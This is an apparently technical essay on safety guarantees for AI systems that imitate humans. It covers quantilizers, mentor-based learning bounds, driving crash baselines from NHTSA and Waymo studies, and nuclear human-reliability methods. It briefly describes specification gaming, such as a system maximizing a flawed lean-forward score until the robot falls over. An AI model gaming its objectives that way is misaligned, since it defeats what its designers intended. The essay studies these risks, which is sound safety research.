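A company may want more than a copy of its courier. It might score each way of driving the round by how quickly the parcels arrive, and ask for a fast one. This is risky because the score measures only speed, and the fastest way might be to drive along pavements.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise that limits how far a system may go in pursuit of a score. Let D(a) be the probability that the courier takes action a, where an action can be a plan for the entire round. A q-quantilizer ranks her possible actions by score, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under D reaches q, and picks at random from that group in proportion to D. With q = 1 it is a pure imitator. With q = 0.01 it picks from the fastest 1% of rounds the courier might drive, and as q approaches zero it picks the fastest round she might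 drive.

Because the quantilizer rescales a share q of her probability to fill the whole, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now give each action a cost c(a) that is never negative and that nobody has to write down or even know. If C is the courier's average cost, the quantilizer's average cost is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{C}{q}.$$

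Let the cost of an action be the probability that it leads to a disaster. If the courier's disaster rate is 10<sup>-6</sup> and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's rate is at most 10<sup>-4</sup>. To guarantee a rate of 10<sup>-6</sup>, the company would need a courier whose rate is 10<sup>-8</sup>. MIRI, which published Taylor's result, notes that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps cost within this limit.

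The factor of 100 is a plausible worst case. The courier's collisions may happen mostly on mornings when she is in a hurry, and those mornings score well for speed. If all her collisions fall in the fastest 1% of rounds, the quantilizer's collision rate is exactly 100 times hers.

The formula also assumes that the quantilizer draws from the courier's real probabilities. If it draws from an imitator of her with error e over the whole round, the additive bound for imitators puts the starting risk at no more than C + e, and the bound after quantilizing is (C + e)/q. With C = 10<sup>-6</sup>, e = 10<sup>-4</sup> and q = 0.01, that bound is just over 1%, nearly all of it from imitation error. The bound applies to a single choice of a complete plan. A system that quantilized ten decisions separately could multiply the risk by 100 each time, which fits MIRI's remark that ordinary quantilizers behave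 poorly in repeated games.

In their 2025 paper on staying close to a trusted policy, Cohen and colleagues raise a related worry about learned predictions of people. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The 2022 imitator already works somewhat like this, since it acts by itself only when every model it treats as plausible gives some chance that the demonstrator would do the same.

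### An explicit assumption about the demonstrator

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, wrote down exactly what the demonstrator has to be like. Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward U, which the designer has written down, and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer left out. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if

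$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[I(a)] \ge -k,$$

which means that the demonstrator's average loss on the unwritten part is no more than k. The idea is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate them properly. A courier whose instructions mention only speed has to show by example that pedestrians matter.

With k in hand, the guarantee for a quantilizer takes one line. If the implicit reward of an action can never be higher than some number c, then

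$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U + I] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

When c = 0, so that the unwritten part contains only harms, the expected unwritten loss is at most k/q, as in Taylor's result. With k = 10<sup>-6</sup> and q = 0.01, raising c from 0 to just 0.01 raises this bound from 0.0001 to about 0.99.

The guarantee fails when the implicit reward has no upper limit. Suppose half of the things a demonstrator might do have an implicit reward of M and the other half have an implicit reward of −M. Her average is zero, so she is adequate with k = 0 however large M is. If the harmful half scores better on the explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses M every time. Carey proves that in this setting every strategy other than exact imitation can have an unlimited expected loss. Exact imitation loses no more than k because it keeps the benefits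 along with the harms.

A k-adequate demonstrator may still cause terrible accidents if she also does enough unrecorded good to balance them. For example, a surgeon who attempts desperate operations could be k-adequate even though some of her patients die early, because others live for decades. A hospital that wants to keep the death rate down needs a limit on the harms alone, and k-adequacy provides one only if no benefits can offset those harms.

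Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded games played by people. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximized those points fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two.

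The guarantee strictly applied only to a pinball game, where the unwritten part of the reward was purely a penalty for a trick that traps the ball. Quantilizing helped most with the hopping robot, where no guarantee applied. Carey points out that the trained systems could only approximate a true quantilizer because they had only samples of human play. These experiments are small, but they suggest that a worst-case guarantee is weak evidence of which method will work best in an ordinary case.

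### Surviving nearly as often as the mentor

Plaut and colleagues measure safety more directly, by the chance of getting through an entire task without a catastrophe. At each step t the agent sees an input x<sub>t</sub>, such as the scene through the windscreen. It then chooses an action y<sub>t</sub> or asks the mentor. Let μ<sub>t</sub>(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and let π<sup>m</sup>(x) be the mentor's action. Multiplying over T steps gives the probability of survival, and regret is the difference between two such products:

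$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It has to learn from what the mentor does, which works only if the mentor's behaviour carries over between similar situations. If x and x′ are a distance d apart, doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ can lower the chance of survival by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

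The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that have disagreed with the mentor. Before it acts, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help. The class of policies it considers must also be simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes don't matter much. Under these conditions, both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tend to zero as T grows.

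The extra conditions are necessary even with a perfect mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove their general impossibility result using a mentor that is certain to avoid catastrophe. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections and let the safe action vary from one section to the next, so the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from advice about another. Unless the agent asks constantly, it never gets advice about most sections and has to guess.

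Progress towards zero regret can be very slow. In their main theorem, regret shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold reduction in regret takes a task 1,000 times as long if n = 1, and 10<sup>21</sup> times as long if n = 10. A street scene needs far more than ten dimensions.

Regret also measures an agent relative to its mentor, so low regret is easy to achieve when the mentor is reckless. The courier who hits someone on one round in a thousand has about a one in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 rounds without hitting anyone. An agent that is certain to hit someone therefore has a regret of less than 0.00005, and such a low regret is no evidence of safety. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should make sure the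 mentor is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

The 2025 sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, defines regret as the expected difference between the logarithms of the two survival probabilities, which makes the comparison more demanding. Roughly, if the regret is r, the agent's chance of survival is at least e<sup>−r</sup> times the mentor's. If the mentor is the reckless courier and r = 0.1, the agent's chance is at least nine-tenths of her one in 22,000. An agent certain to crash would have infinite regret.

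The bound on log regret contains a factor of 1/μ<sub>0</sub>, where μ<sub>0</sub> is the lowest chance of survival for any action in any situation. If some action is fatal 999 times in 1,000, the bound becomes a thousand times larger, and if some action is always fatal, the bound doesn't apply. The paper also gives a version that avoids this problem by using a sum of risks instead of logarithms.

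Both versions judge the mentor in the situations the agent got into, since the products above use the same x<sub>t</sub> for the agent and the mentor. So here too the mentor's risk isn't the human baseline, and an agent that leaves the courier in a skid with no hope of recovery has little regret for that moment.

The sequel's main theorem deals with this by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. If each step earns 1 before a catastrophe and 0 afterwards, an agent that reaches a disaster the courier would have avoided loses reward at every later step. The total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. But the theorem limits the fraction of time lost and does not directly limit the probability of a disaster. The sequel also acknowledges that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when n is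 large, and that the algorithm needs a flawless way to judge how similar two situations are.

Allowing the mentor to be fallible weakens the performance guarantee. This agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its advisor.

### A fixed budget, or no mentor at all

Some recent work uses a fixed limit instead of a comparison with a person. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a learning agent has an existing policy to fall back on, called the prior, and a budget d for expected cost. Before each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the prior took over, based on the worst model of the world that still fits the data. If the total would exceed d, the agent hands over to the prior permanently. The expected total cost stays below d whether or not this happens.

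That guarantee is absolute, but it still depends on the demonstrator. If the prior is a copy of the courier and handing over to her would break the budget from the first step, there is nothing to certify. So instead of assuming that she is safe, the agent must use data to establish an upper limit on her cost. The cost is also discounted, so harm counts for less the later it comes, and a disaster ten years away might use up hardly any of the budget.

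*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always earns zero. The policy works in familiar situations, its results change gradually as situations become less familiar, and its losses have no limit. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret, and that no algorithm can learn when acting is worthwhile if every situation is very unfamiliar. When inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm's average regret per round approaches zero, though its total regret may keep growing and the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

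The assumption here is that doing nothing is safe, rather than that the demonstrator is safe. This fits a program that decides whether to approve a loan better than a van in traffic, where doing nothing can be dangerous. Neither paper tightens the 2022 bound for imitators.

The table sets out what each result requires, and what it gives when the human baseline is 10<sup>-6</sup> for the whole task.

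| Result | What it needs from the human | What it gives for a baseline of 10<sup>-6</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (one decision, two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.1) | Any baseline, but the bound is below 1 only under about 2 × 10<sup>-22</sup> | Nothing from the theorem (28 + 0.2); at most 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> by the direct argument |
| Taylor's quantilizer, q = 0.01 | A low average cost, with no negative costs | At most 10<sup>-4</sup> |
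| Carey, q = 0.01 | An average unwritten loss of at most k = 10<sup>-6</sup> | An expected unwritten loss of at most 10<sup>-4</sup> if there are no unwritten benefits; no limit if they are unbounded |
| Plaut and colleagues | A high chance of survival in the situations the agent meets | If the baseline holds in those situations, at most 10<sup>-6</sup> plus a regret that tends to zero as the task gets longer |
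| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | A mentor who earns a high reward when acting alone | Average reward per step close to the mentor's on long tasks; no figure for the disaster itself |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | A fallback policy whose worst plausible cost is below d | An expected discounted cost below d, if the agent can certify the fallback |
| Liaw and Plaut | No mentor, but a way of doing nothing that is always safe | No figure that depends on the baseline |

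## Driving as a case of a measured human baseline

The calculations so far took the courier's risk as given. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for most dangerous tasks, but it can be estimated for driving because governments have counted road deaths and estimated miles driven for decades. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, publishes the count. The latest official rate is in its November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which estimates that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles of travel. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 for all of 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024.

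Using such a number as the human baseline in a bound requires specifying which event it counts, its unit of exposure, and which drivers it averages over (the reference class).

### Which event

The courier's bad event was hitting a pedestrian during a round, but the national rate includes every road death, whoever was at fault. If her round is 50 miles long, a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 0.55 deaths per million rounds. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report from a transportation research group, counts 6,529 pedestrians among the dead of 2025, which works out to about one pedestrian death per ten million rounds.

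Injuries are far more common. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas, estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same streets. Its figures imply that human drivers would have about 0.34 crashes with an injured pedestrian per million miles, or 17 per million rounds. The "careful" courier of the earlier examples, who hits someone once in a million rounds, would be far safer than the average human driver on those streets.

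Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, calculated human rates for many kinds of crash. They all work at Waymo, but their data are public. The table gives the number of passenger vehicles involved in each kind of crash per million miles driven in 2022, excluding highways.

| Event | United States | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | San Francisco County |
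|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury (two estimates) | 8.94 or 19.8 | 9.43 or 21.0 | 10.49 or 17.6 |
| Crash in police records | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 |
| Reported injury | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 |
| Injury, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 |
| Airbag deployed | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Death | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

On the higher estimate, a crash with any damage is about 1,100 times as common as a fatal one. The choice of event also changes how the places compare. San Francisco's rate of police-recorded crashes is 36% higher than Phoenix's, but its rate of reported injuries is more than three times as high. This may be partly because some Californian police forces don't send minor crashes to the state database. For deaths, the ratio is about 1.6, but the San Francisco figure is based on only 34 vehicles.

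The table counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because an imitator replaces one driver, and most crashes involve more than one. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues found several published studies that mistakenly compared crashes per mile for people with crashed vehicles per mile for driverless cars, which makes people look almost twice as safe as they are.

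### Per mile, per hour or per career

In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than in 2019, but road deaths rose 7%. TRIP puts the rise in deaths per mile at 21%. Someone planning how many hospital beds to prepare would use the rise in total deaths, while someone deciding whether to make a trip would use the rise in deaths per mile.

The unit matters just as much when comparing roads. Subtracting the street figures of Scanlon and colleagues from their figures for all roads leaves about 1.3 crashed vehicles per million miles on highways, against 4.1 on streets, so the crash rate per mile is about three times as high on streets. But if traffic averages 60 miles an hour on highways and 25 on streets, the rates per million hours are about 80 and 103, and most of the difference disappears. A company that has to deliver parcels to fixed addresses should count miles,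 while one that pays for eight-hour shifts might reasonably count hours.

A courier who drives 10,000 rounds in a career covers 500,000 miles. At the 2025 fatality rate, that is about one death for every 180 careers, or one for every two billion decisions if she makes 1,000 decisions per round. Both figures express the same fatality rate, but the human baseline and the imitation error in a bound must be in the same unit. With an imitation error of one in ten thousand per round, the human fatality rate would contribute less than 1% of the bound.

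### Whose driving

The national rate for 2024, 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, averages over very different kinds of travel and describes both motorcycle and car travel poorly. By TRIP's count, 28 motorcyclists died that year per 100 million miles of motorcycle travel, compared with 0.78 car occupants per 100 million miles.

It also averages over drunk drivers, speeding drivers and teenagers who passed their test last week. To leave a group out, one needs its share of the deaths, d, and its share of the miles, m. If R is the overall rate, the rate for everyone else is

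$$R' = R\,\frac{1-d}{1-m}.$$

Suppose that 30% of road deaths involve a drunk driver, which is close to recent US figures, and that drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles, which is a guess. Leaving them out lowers the 2025 rate from 1.10 to 0.79. Changing the guess to 5% raises the sober rate only to 0.81, but it cuts the drunk drivers' rate from 16.5 to 6.6.

Speeding is different because so many people do it. If 30% of deaths involved speeding and drivers were speeding for 30% of their miles, excluding those miles would not change the death rate per mile. Excluding very young drivers has little effect because they drive so little. If they had three times the death rate of everyone else and drove 3% of the miles, the national rate without them would be about 6% lower.

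These reductions can't be added together, because many of the same deaths would be counted twice. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* reports that young drivers and impaired drivers both have more than their share of fatal crashes that involve speeding.

The figure of 0.79, which leaves out drunk drivers, describes roads with none on them. A sober courier still shares the road with drunk drivers, and some of the deaths that the calculation removed were in crashes between a drunk driver and a sober one. Her own chance of being in a fatal crash is therefore higher than 0.79 suggests.

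### How researchers built a benchmark for driverless cars

Driverless taxis do not purely imitate human drivers. Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits even when ordinary drivers don't, and the cars can request help from a remote human. Their safety record is therefore little evidence for or against the theorems on imitation. It is useful here because researchers had to measure how safely people drive in order to judge the cars, and they have measured this more carefully than human performance on almost any other task.

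The human baseline first has to match where the automated cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues restricted the human data to passenger vehicles on streets, excluding highways, in the counties where the cars operate. Excluding highways raises the national rate of police-recorded crashes by 19%, so a baseline covering all roads would make human drivers look too safe. Waymo now also weights the human rate in each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. Among later benchmarks, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) added freeways, and *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covered fatal crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas.

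Unreported crashes are a harder problem. During the period these studies cover, companies had to report driverless-car crashes with any damage, while people often don't report a scraped bumper. In one estimate that Scanlon and colleagues use, police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Each recorded injury crash therefore represents about 1.5 actual ones, and each recorded damage-only crash represents 2.5. A competing estimate puts the unreported share of damage-only crashes at 84%, so each recorded one represents more than six. This is why the top row of the table has two figures.

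Even severe injuries are often missing from police records. A San Francisco study compared these records with hospital records and found no police report for 28% of severely injured pedestrians and 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants. Waymo does not correct for this in its benchmark for serious injuries, so the benchmark probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless systems and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to police. This avoided having to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%of the driverless crashes. Over about 50 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles,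 compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

That interval accounts for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for errors in judging which crashes people report or for differences between the roads Waymo and the human drivers used. Local results can also be very uncertain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

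Waymo's own comparisons cover a rapidly growing number of miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of how driverless and human crashes differ in kind, reports that in 2024 Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, over which Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

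The last figure comes from roughly three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. If we treat the benchmark as exact and allow only for chance in such a small count, the reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Empty cars also lowered the injury counts, since nearly half the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

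Two quite different ways of handling unreported crashes agree, which is good evidence that the reduction is real. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for other companies, because those companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often the cars crash.

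### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo's cars had no fatal crash over the 50 million miles they drove in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering Waymo's distance without a fatal crash.

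Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to have an 80% chance of showing a real difference from human drivers. A fleet with half the human rate would need about 15 million miles for injuries and 1.45 billion for deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately and counts them together with serious injuries. Serious injuries may be a good guide to deaths, but the two are not guaranteed to fall in proportion.

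Simulation offers some evidence without requiring more driving on real roads. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, a driverless car could also have fatal crashes of kinds that people almost never have, and a set of reconstructed human crashes would not contain them.

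### The average driver and the careful one

All these benchmarks describe how people drive on average, including when they are drunk, angry or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues distinguish this from how well a person could drive, and consider both comparisons legitimate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company wants a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver", since it would be too easy to beat drivers at their worst. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. But it can't turn that model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

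The law tends to use the better driver as its baseline, as with the careful and competent driver of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. Its guidance includes a model driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognizing that another car is cutting in. At 60 kilometres an hour, the driver's car travels 12.5 metres in that time, compared with 33 metres if the driver is reading a message and takes two seconds.

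Researchers can measure the average driver's crash rate. The careful and competent driver is a norm for how people ought to drive, and it still holds if most drivers fall short of it. A court can apply the norm to a single crash by asking whether the driver should have braked sooner. A safety bound requires a crash rate for drivers who meet the norm, and neither the regulation nor the Act gives one.

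An imitator trained on ordinary drivers would lapse as often as they do. Suppose the driver is drunk in one of every hundred recorded rounds. An imitator that remembers the whole round learns that a driver who has been weaving will probably keep weaving. If it copies accurately, it will drive about one round in a hundred as if drunk. An imitator with no memory can't keep the drunk rounds separate, so it may spread the same lapses across all the rounds it drives.

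The imitator also copies the effects of a driver's distraction. For example, a camera on the van may record a child stepping off the kerb while the driver looks at a phone and keeps going. The imitator isn't distracted, but its training data contain a clearly visible child and a driver who doesn't brake, so it learns to give not braking some probability in that situation.

The error in treating such a system as a copy of the careful driver can be written down. Let c be the total variation distance between careful driving and the recorded driving over a whole round, and let e be the imitation error as before. Distances of this kind add up at worst, so

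$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B) \le P_{\text{careful}}(B) + c + e.$$

More recordings of the same drivers reduce e but not c. To match the careful driver's safety record, engineers have to copy different drivers or remove the bad driving from the data.

### Mistakes that never become deaths

Even a perfect measurement of the average driver would not measure the driver alone. Leaving aside crashes that other people cause, the death rate is a product:

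$$\frac{\text{deaths}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{mistakes}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{mistake}} \times \frac{\text{deaths}}{\text{crash}}.$$

Drivers have the most influence over how many mistakes they make. Whether a mistake leads to a crash depends heavily on brakes, road design and other people. According to figures Waymo cites, cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often. An oncoming driver may also swerve, or a passenger may shout a warning. Whether a crash then kills someone depends on seat belts, airbags and emergency care. NHTSA cites research in which giving blood to patients with severe bleeding before they reached hospital cut deaths among them by 37%. Wider use of that treatment would lower the road death rate even if nobody drove better.

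Suppose drivers make a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. On US streets, about four vehicles per million miles are in a police-recorded crash, so at least 99% of those mistakes would not lead to one. An imitator that made the same mistakes where nothing caught them could crash over 200 times as often. The mistake rate is hypothetical, but the true rate can't be worked out from crash records, because they leave out mistakes that somebody caught.

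Laws affect the human driving record both by changing how people drive and by letting others stop dangerous drivers. A driver who slows down for fear of a fine leaves that slower driving in the data, and the imitator learns it without needing to fear a fine. But police who stop a drunk driver halfway home, and courts that take away a dangerous driver's licence, prevent crashes by intervening from outside. The imitator gets that protection only if someone is still watching for bad driving and can take the system off the road. Similarly, an imitator driving an empty van has no passenger to shout a warning.

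The fairness condition in the theorems requires the world to respond to the imitator as it would to the person. This may be roughly true for a van on the courier's usual streets, if other drivers give it as much room as they would give the courier and somebody maintains the brakes. If the company sends the van where those protections are missing, the average driver's record is no longer the right baseline, because people have not driven there without them.

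## Human error and misconduct in other hazardous work

Few dangerous jobs have a record as good as the one for driving, and many of the figures that do exist cover only one way for a person to cause a disaster. The courier might mean to brake and press the accelerator instead, which is a slip. She might decide that the old bridge will hold her van and be wrong, which is bad judgement. Or she might drive into a crowd on purpose. If we assign each disaster to one main cause, her baseline is a sum:

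$$P_{\text{human}}(B) = P_{\text{slip}}(B) + P_{\text{judgement}}(B) + P_{\text{intent}}(B).$$

Measuring only one term of the baseline gives a minimum for the total, and official statistics sometimes leave a term out. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 136 deaths in accidents in 2015. It excluded 374 deaths on two other flights because it classed the loss of each plane as a deliberate act. The co-pilot crashed one plane, and a bomb probably destroyed the other.

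The terms also need different kinds of data. Nearly everyone makes slips, so researchers can count them by watching a few dozen people in a simulator. Judgement depends much more on the situation, so studying it requires a simulator that reproduces the situation, or records from many real ones. Deliberate harm comes from very few people, who would hide their plans from a researcher. The best evidence is the rate given opportunity, which is the number of real cases divided by the number of people who had the means.

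### Estimating the rate of slips

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use methods called human reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to make errors. One of the oldest, THERP, comes from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as turning a switch, gives each step an error probability and combines the probabilities.

HEART, which Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, starts with a nominal error probability for the whole task. This is 0.0004 for a completely familiar, well-designed routine task and 0.55 for an unfamiliar task done at speed. The analyst then multiplies the probability by a factor for each bad condition, such as 11 for a severe shortage of time. If the analyst judges that the shortage applies at half strength, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the routine task's error probability rises to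 0.0024.

SPAR-H is a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses in its own risk models. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, describe five steps:

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis means any thinking, down to simply deciding to act, and starts at 0.01. Action means carrying the decision out, and starts at 0.001.
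2. Rate eight working conditions, each of which has a multiplier.
3. Multiply, and add the diagnosis and action parts together.
4. Raise the result if an earlier error makes this one more likely.
5. Check that the result is not below the floor of 10<sup>-5</sup>.

The 2005 manual by David Gertman and colleagues gives these multipliers for diagnosis. A nominal condition has a multiplier of 1. Failure is certain if the operator does not have enough time to do the task or is unfit to do it.

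| Condition | Best level | Worst level short of certain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 | 10 |
| Stress | 1 | 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 10 |
| Procedures | 0.5 | 50 |
| Instruments and controls | 0.5 | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 | 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 2 |

An operator with good conditions throughout could therefore get a tiny error probability, so the method sets a floor. Whaley and colleagues justify it with heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An estimated error probability of one in a million leaves out the operator's chance of dying at the controls, which is about as large. The smaller the estimate, the more such unlikely causes matter. Extra time doesn't remove all of them, since the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours to correct their mistakes in the 1979 accident.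 Whaley and colleagues expect most error probabilities in accident response to lie between 0.1 and 10<sup>-4</sup>. They think the evidence supports extremely low rates only for highly repetitive, highly skilled work, such as taking weapons apart.

The floor is a convention, not a measurement, but it is far above the human baseline of about 2 × 10<sup>-22</sup> below which the 2022 imitation theorem gives a useful bound, even in the easiest case. An analyst using errors at the SPAR-H floor could justify such a low baseline only by showing that the disaster requires at least five independent errors. Independence is hard to defend if one crew makes all five, because a crew that has misunderstood the situation tends to keep acting on that misunderstanding until something corrects it. NRC's guide to good practice recommends a floor of 10<sup>-5</sup> for combinations of errors too, although Whaley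 and colleagues allow lower values if the analyst has a good argument for independence.

### A burst tube in the control room

In an international study at the Halden reactor project in Norway, 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents, and teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail without seeing the results. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) covers the part of the study about a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets reactor water leak into the steam system. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it.

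In the harder version of the accident, a steam pipe breaks at the same moment and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak fail. The crew has 25 minutes. A team from NRC applied SPAR-H and chose two adverse conditions, high stress and moderate complexity, each with a multiplier of 2. The calculation is short:

- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04
- Action: 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004
- Total: 0.044

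So this team expected about one crew in 23 to be late, but seven of the 14 were. All 14 crews eventually isolated the right generator, the slowest after 45 minutes. Bye and colleagues count one late crew out of 14 in the ordinary version of the accident, which had a limit of 20 minutes.

A second team, from Idaho National Laboratory, where SPAR-H was developed, predicted 0.72 for the harder version. It also treated the failed readings as misleading instruments, which have a multiplier of 50. Adding that multiplier to the first team's two gives 200, and 0.01 × 200 is 2, which can't be a probability. For such cases SPAR-H has a correction, in which p is the starting value and m the combined multiplier:

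$$\frac{pm}{p(m-1)+1}.$$

This gives failure probabilities of 0.67 for diagnosis, 0.17 for action, and 0.72 for at least one of the two. The Idaho team may have reached its figure by another combination, but the calculation shows how much one choice can affect the result. The two teams applied the same manual to the same accident, and their answers differed by a factor of 16. The NRC team had taken the instrument category to mean bad design, not broken equipment, which Bye and colleagues blame on unclear guidance.

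Later in the same accident, a relief valve sticks partly open and the crew has five minutes to order a backup valve closed. For seven crews, the indicator correctly showed that the relief valve was open, and all seven gave the order within three minutes. For the other seven, it wrongly showed that the valve was closed. None of them gave the order in time, and three never did. For crews with the false indicator, the NRC team had predicted a failure rate of 0.004 and the Idaho team 0.836. If the NRC's rate were correct and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would be about one in 60 quadrillion.

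The Idaho team's predictions were less accurate for easier tasks. For three of them, which involved cooling the reactor or lowering its pressure, the team predicted failure rates of 0.001 to 0.002, or about one failure in 750 runs, but two failures occurred in 42 runs.

The valve result also shows that the human error rate for closing a valve depends on the instruments as well as the people. The rate went from 0 out of 7 to 7 out of 7 with a change in one indicator. An operator's baseline error rate over a year therefore depends mostly on how often that indicator is wrong, and an imitator trained on ordinary shifts might never have seen it wrong.

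### How well the methods predicted crews

The disagreement between the two SPAR-H teams was not unusual. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* combines the international study with a smaller American one that had four crews. With the highest and lowest predictions for each burst-tube task excluded, the rest differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. For accidents in which the plant lost its feedwater, they differed by a factor of about ten. No method's predictions were consistently more conservative than the others', so NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* warns against treating any of the methods as a safe overestimate.

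Most methods distinguished very hard tasks from easy ones, but they tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at the hardest. In the American study, all four crews failed to stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump in time, and most predictions of the failure rate were too low. All the analysts agreed on which task was easiest, and every crew that tried it succeeded, but the analysts' predicted failure rates for it varied by a factor of about 1,000.

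In the harder version of the feedwater accidents, seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to meet the first deadline, but all seven started it before the second. Many analysts had assumed that a crew that failed once would be more likely to fail again. The NRC points out that new information can also help a crew correct its mistake.

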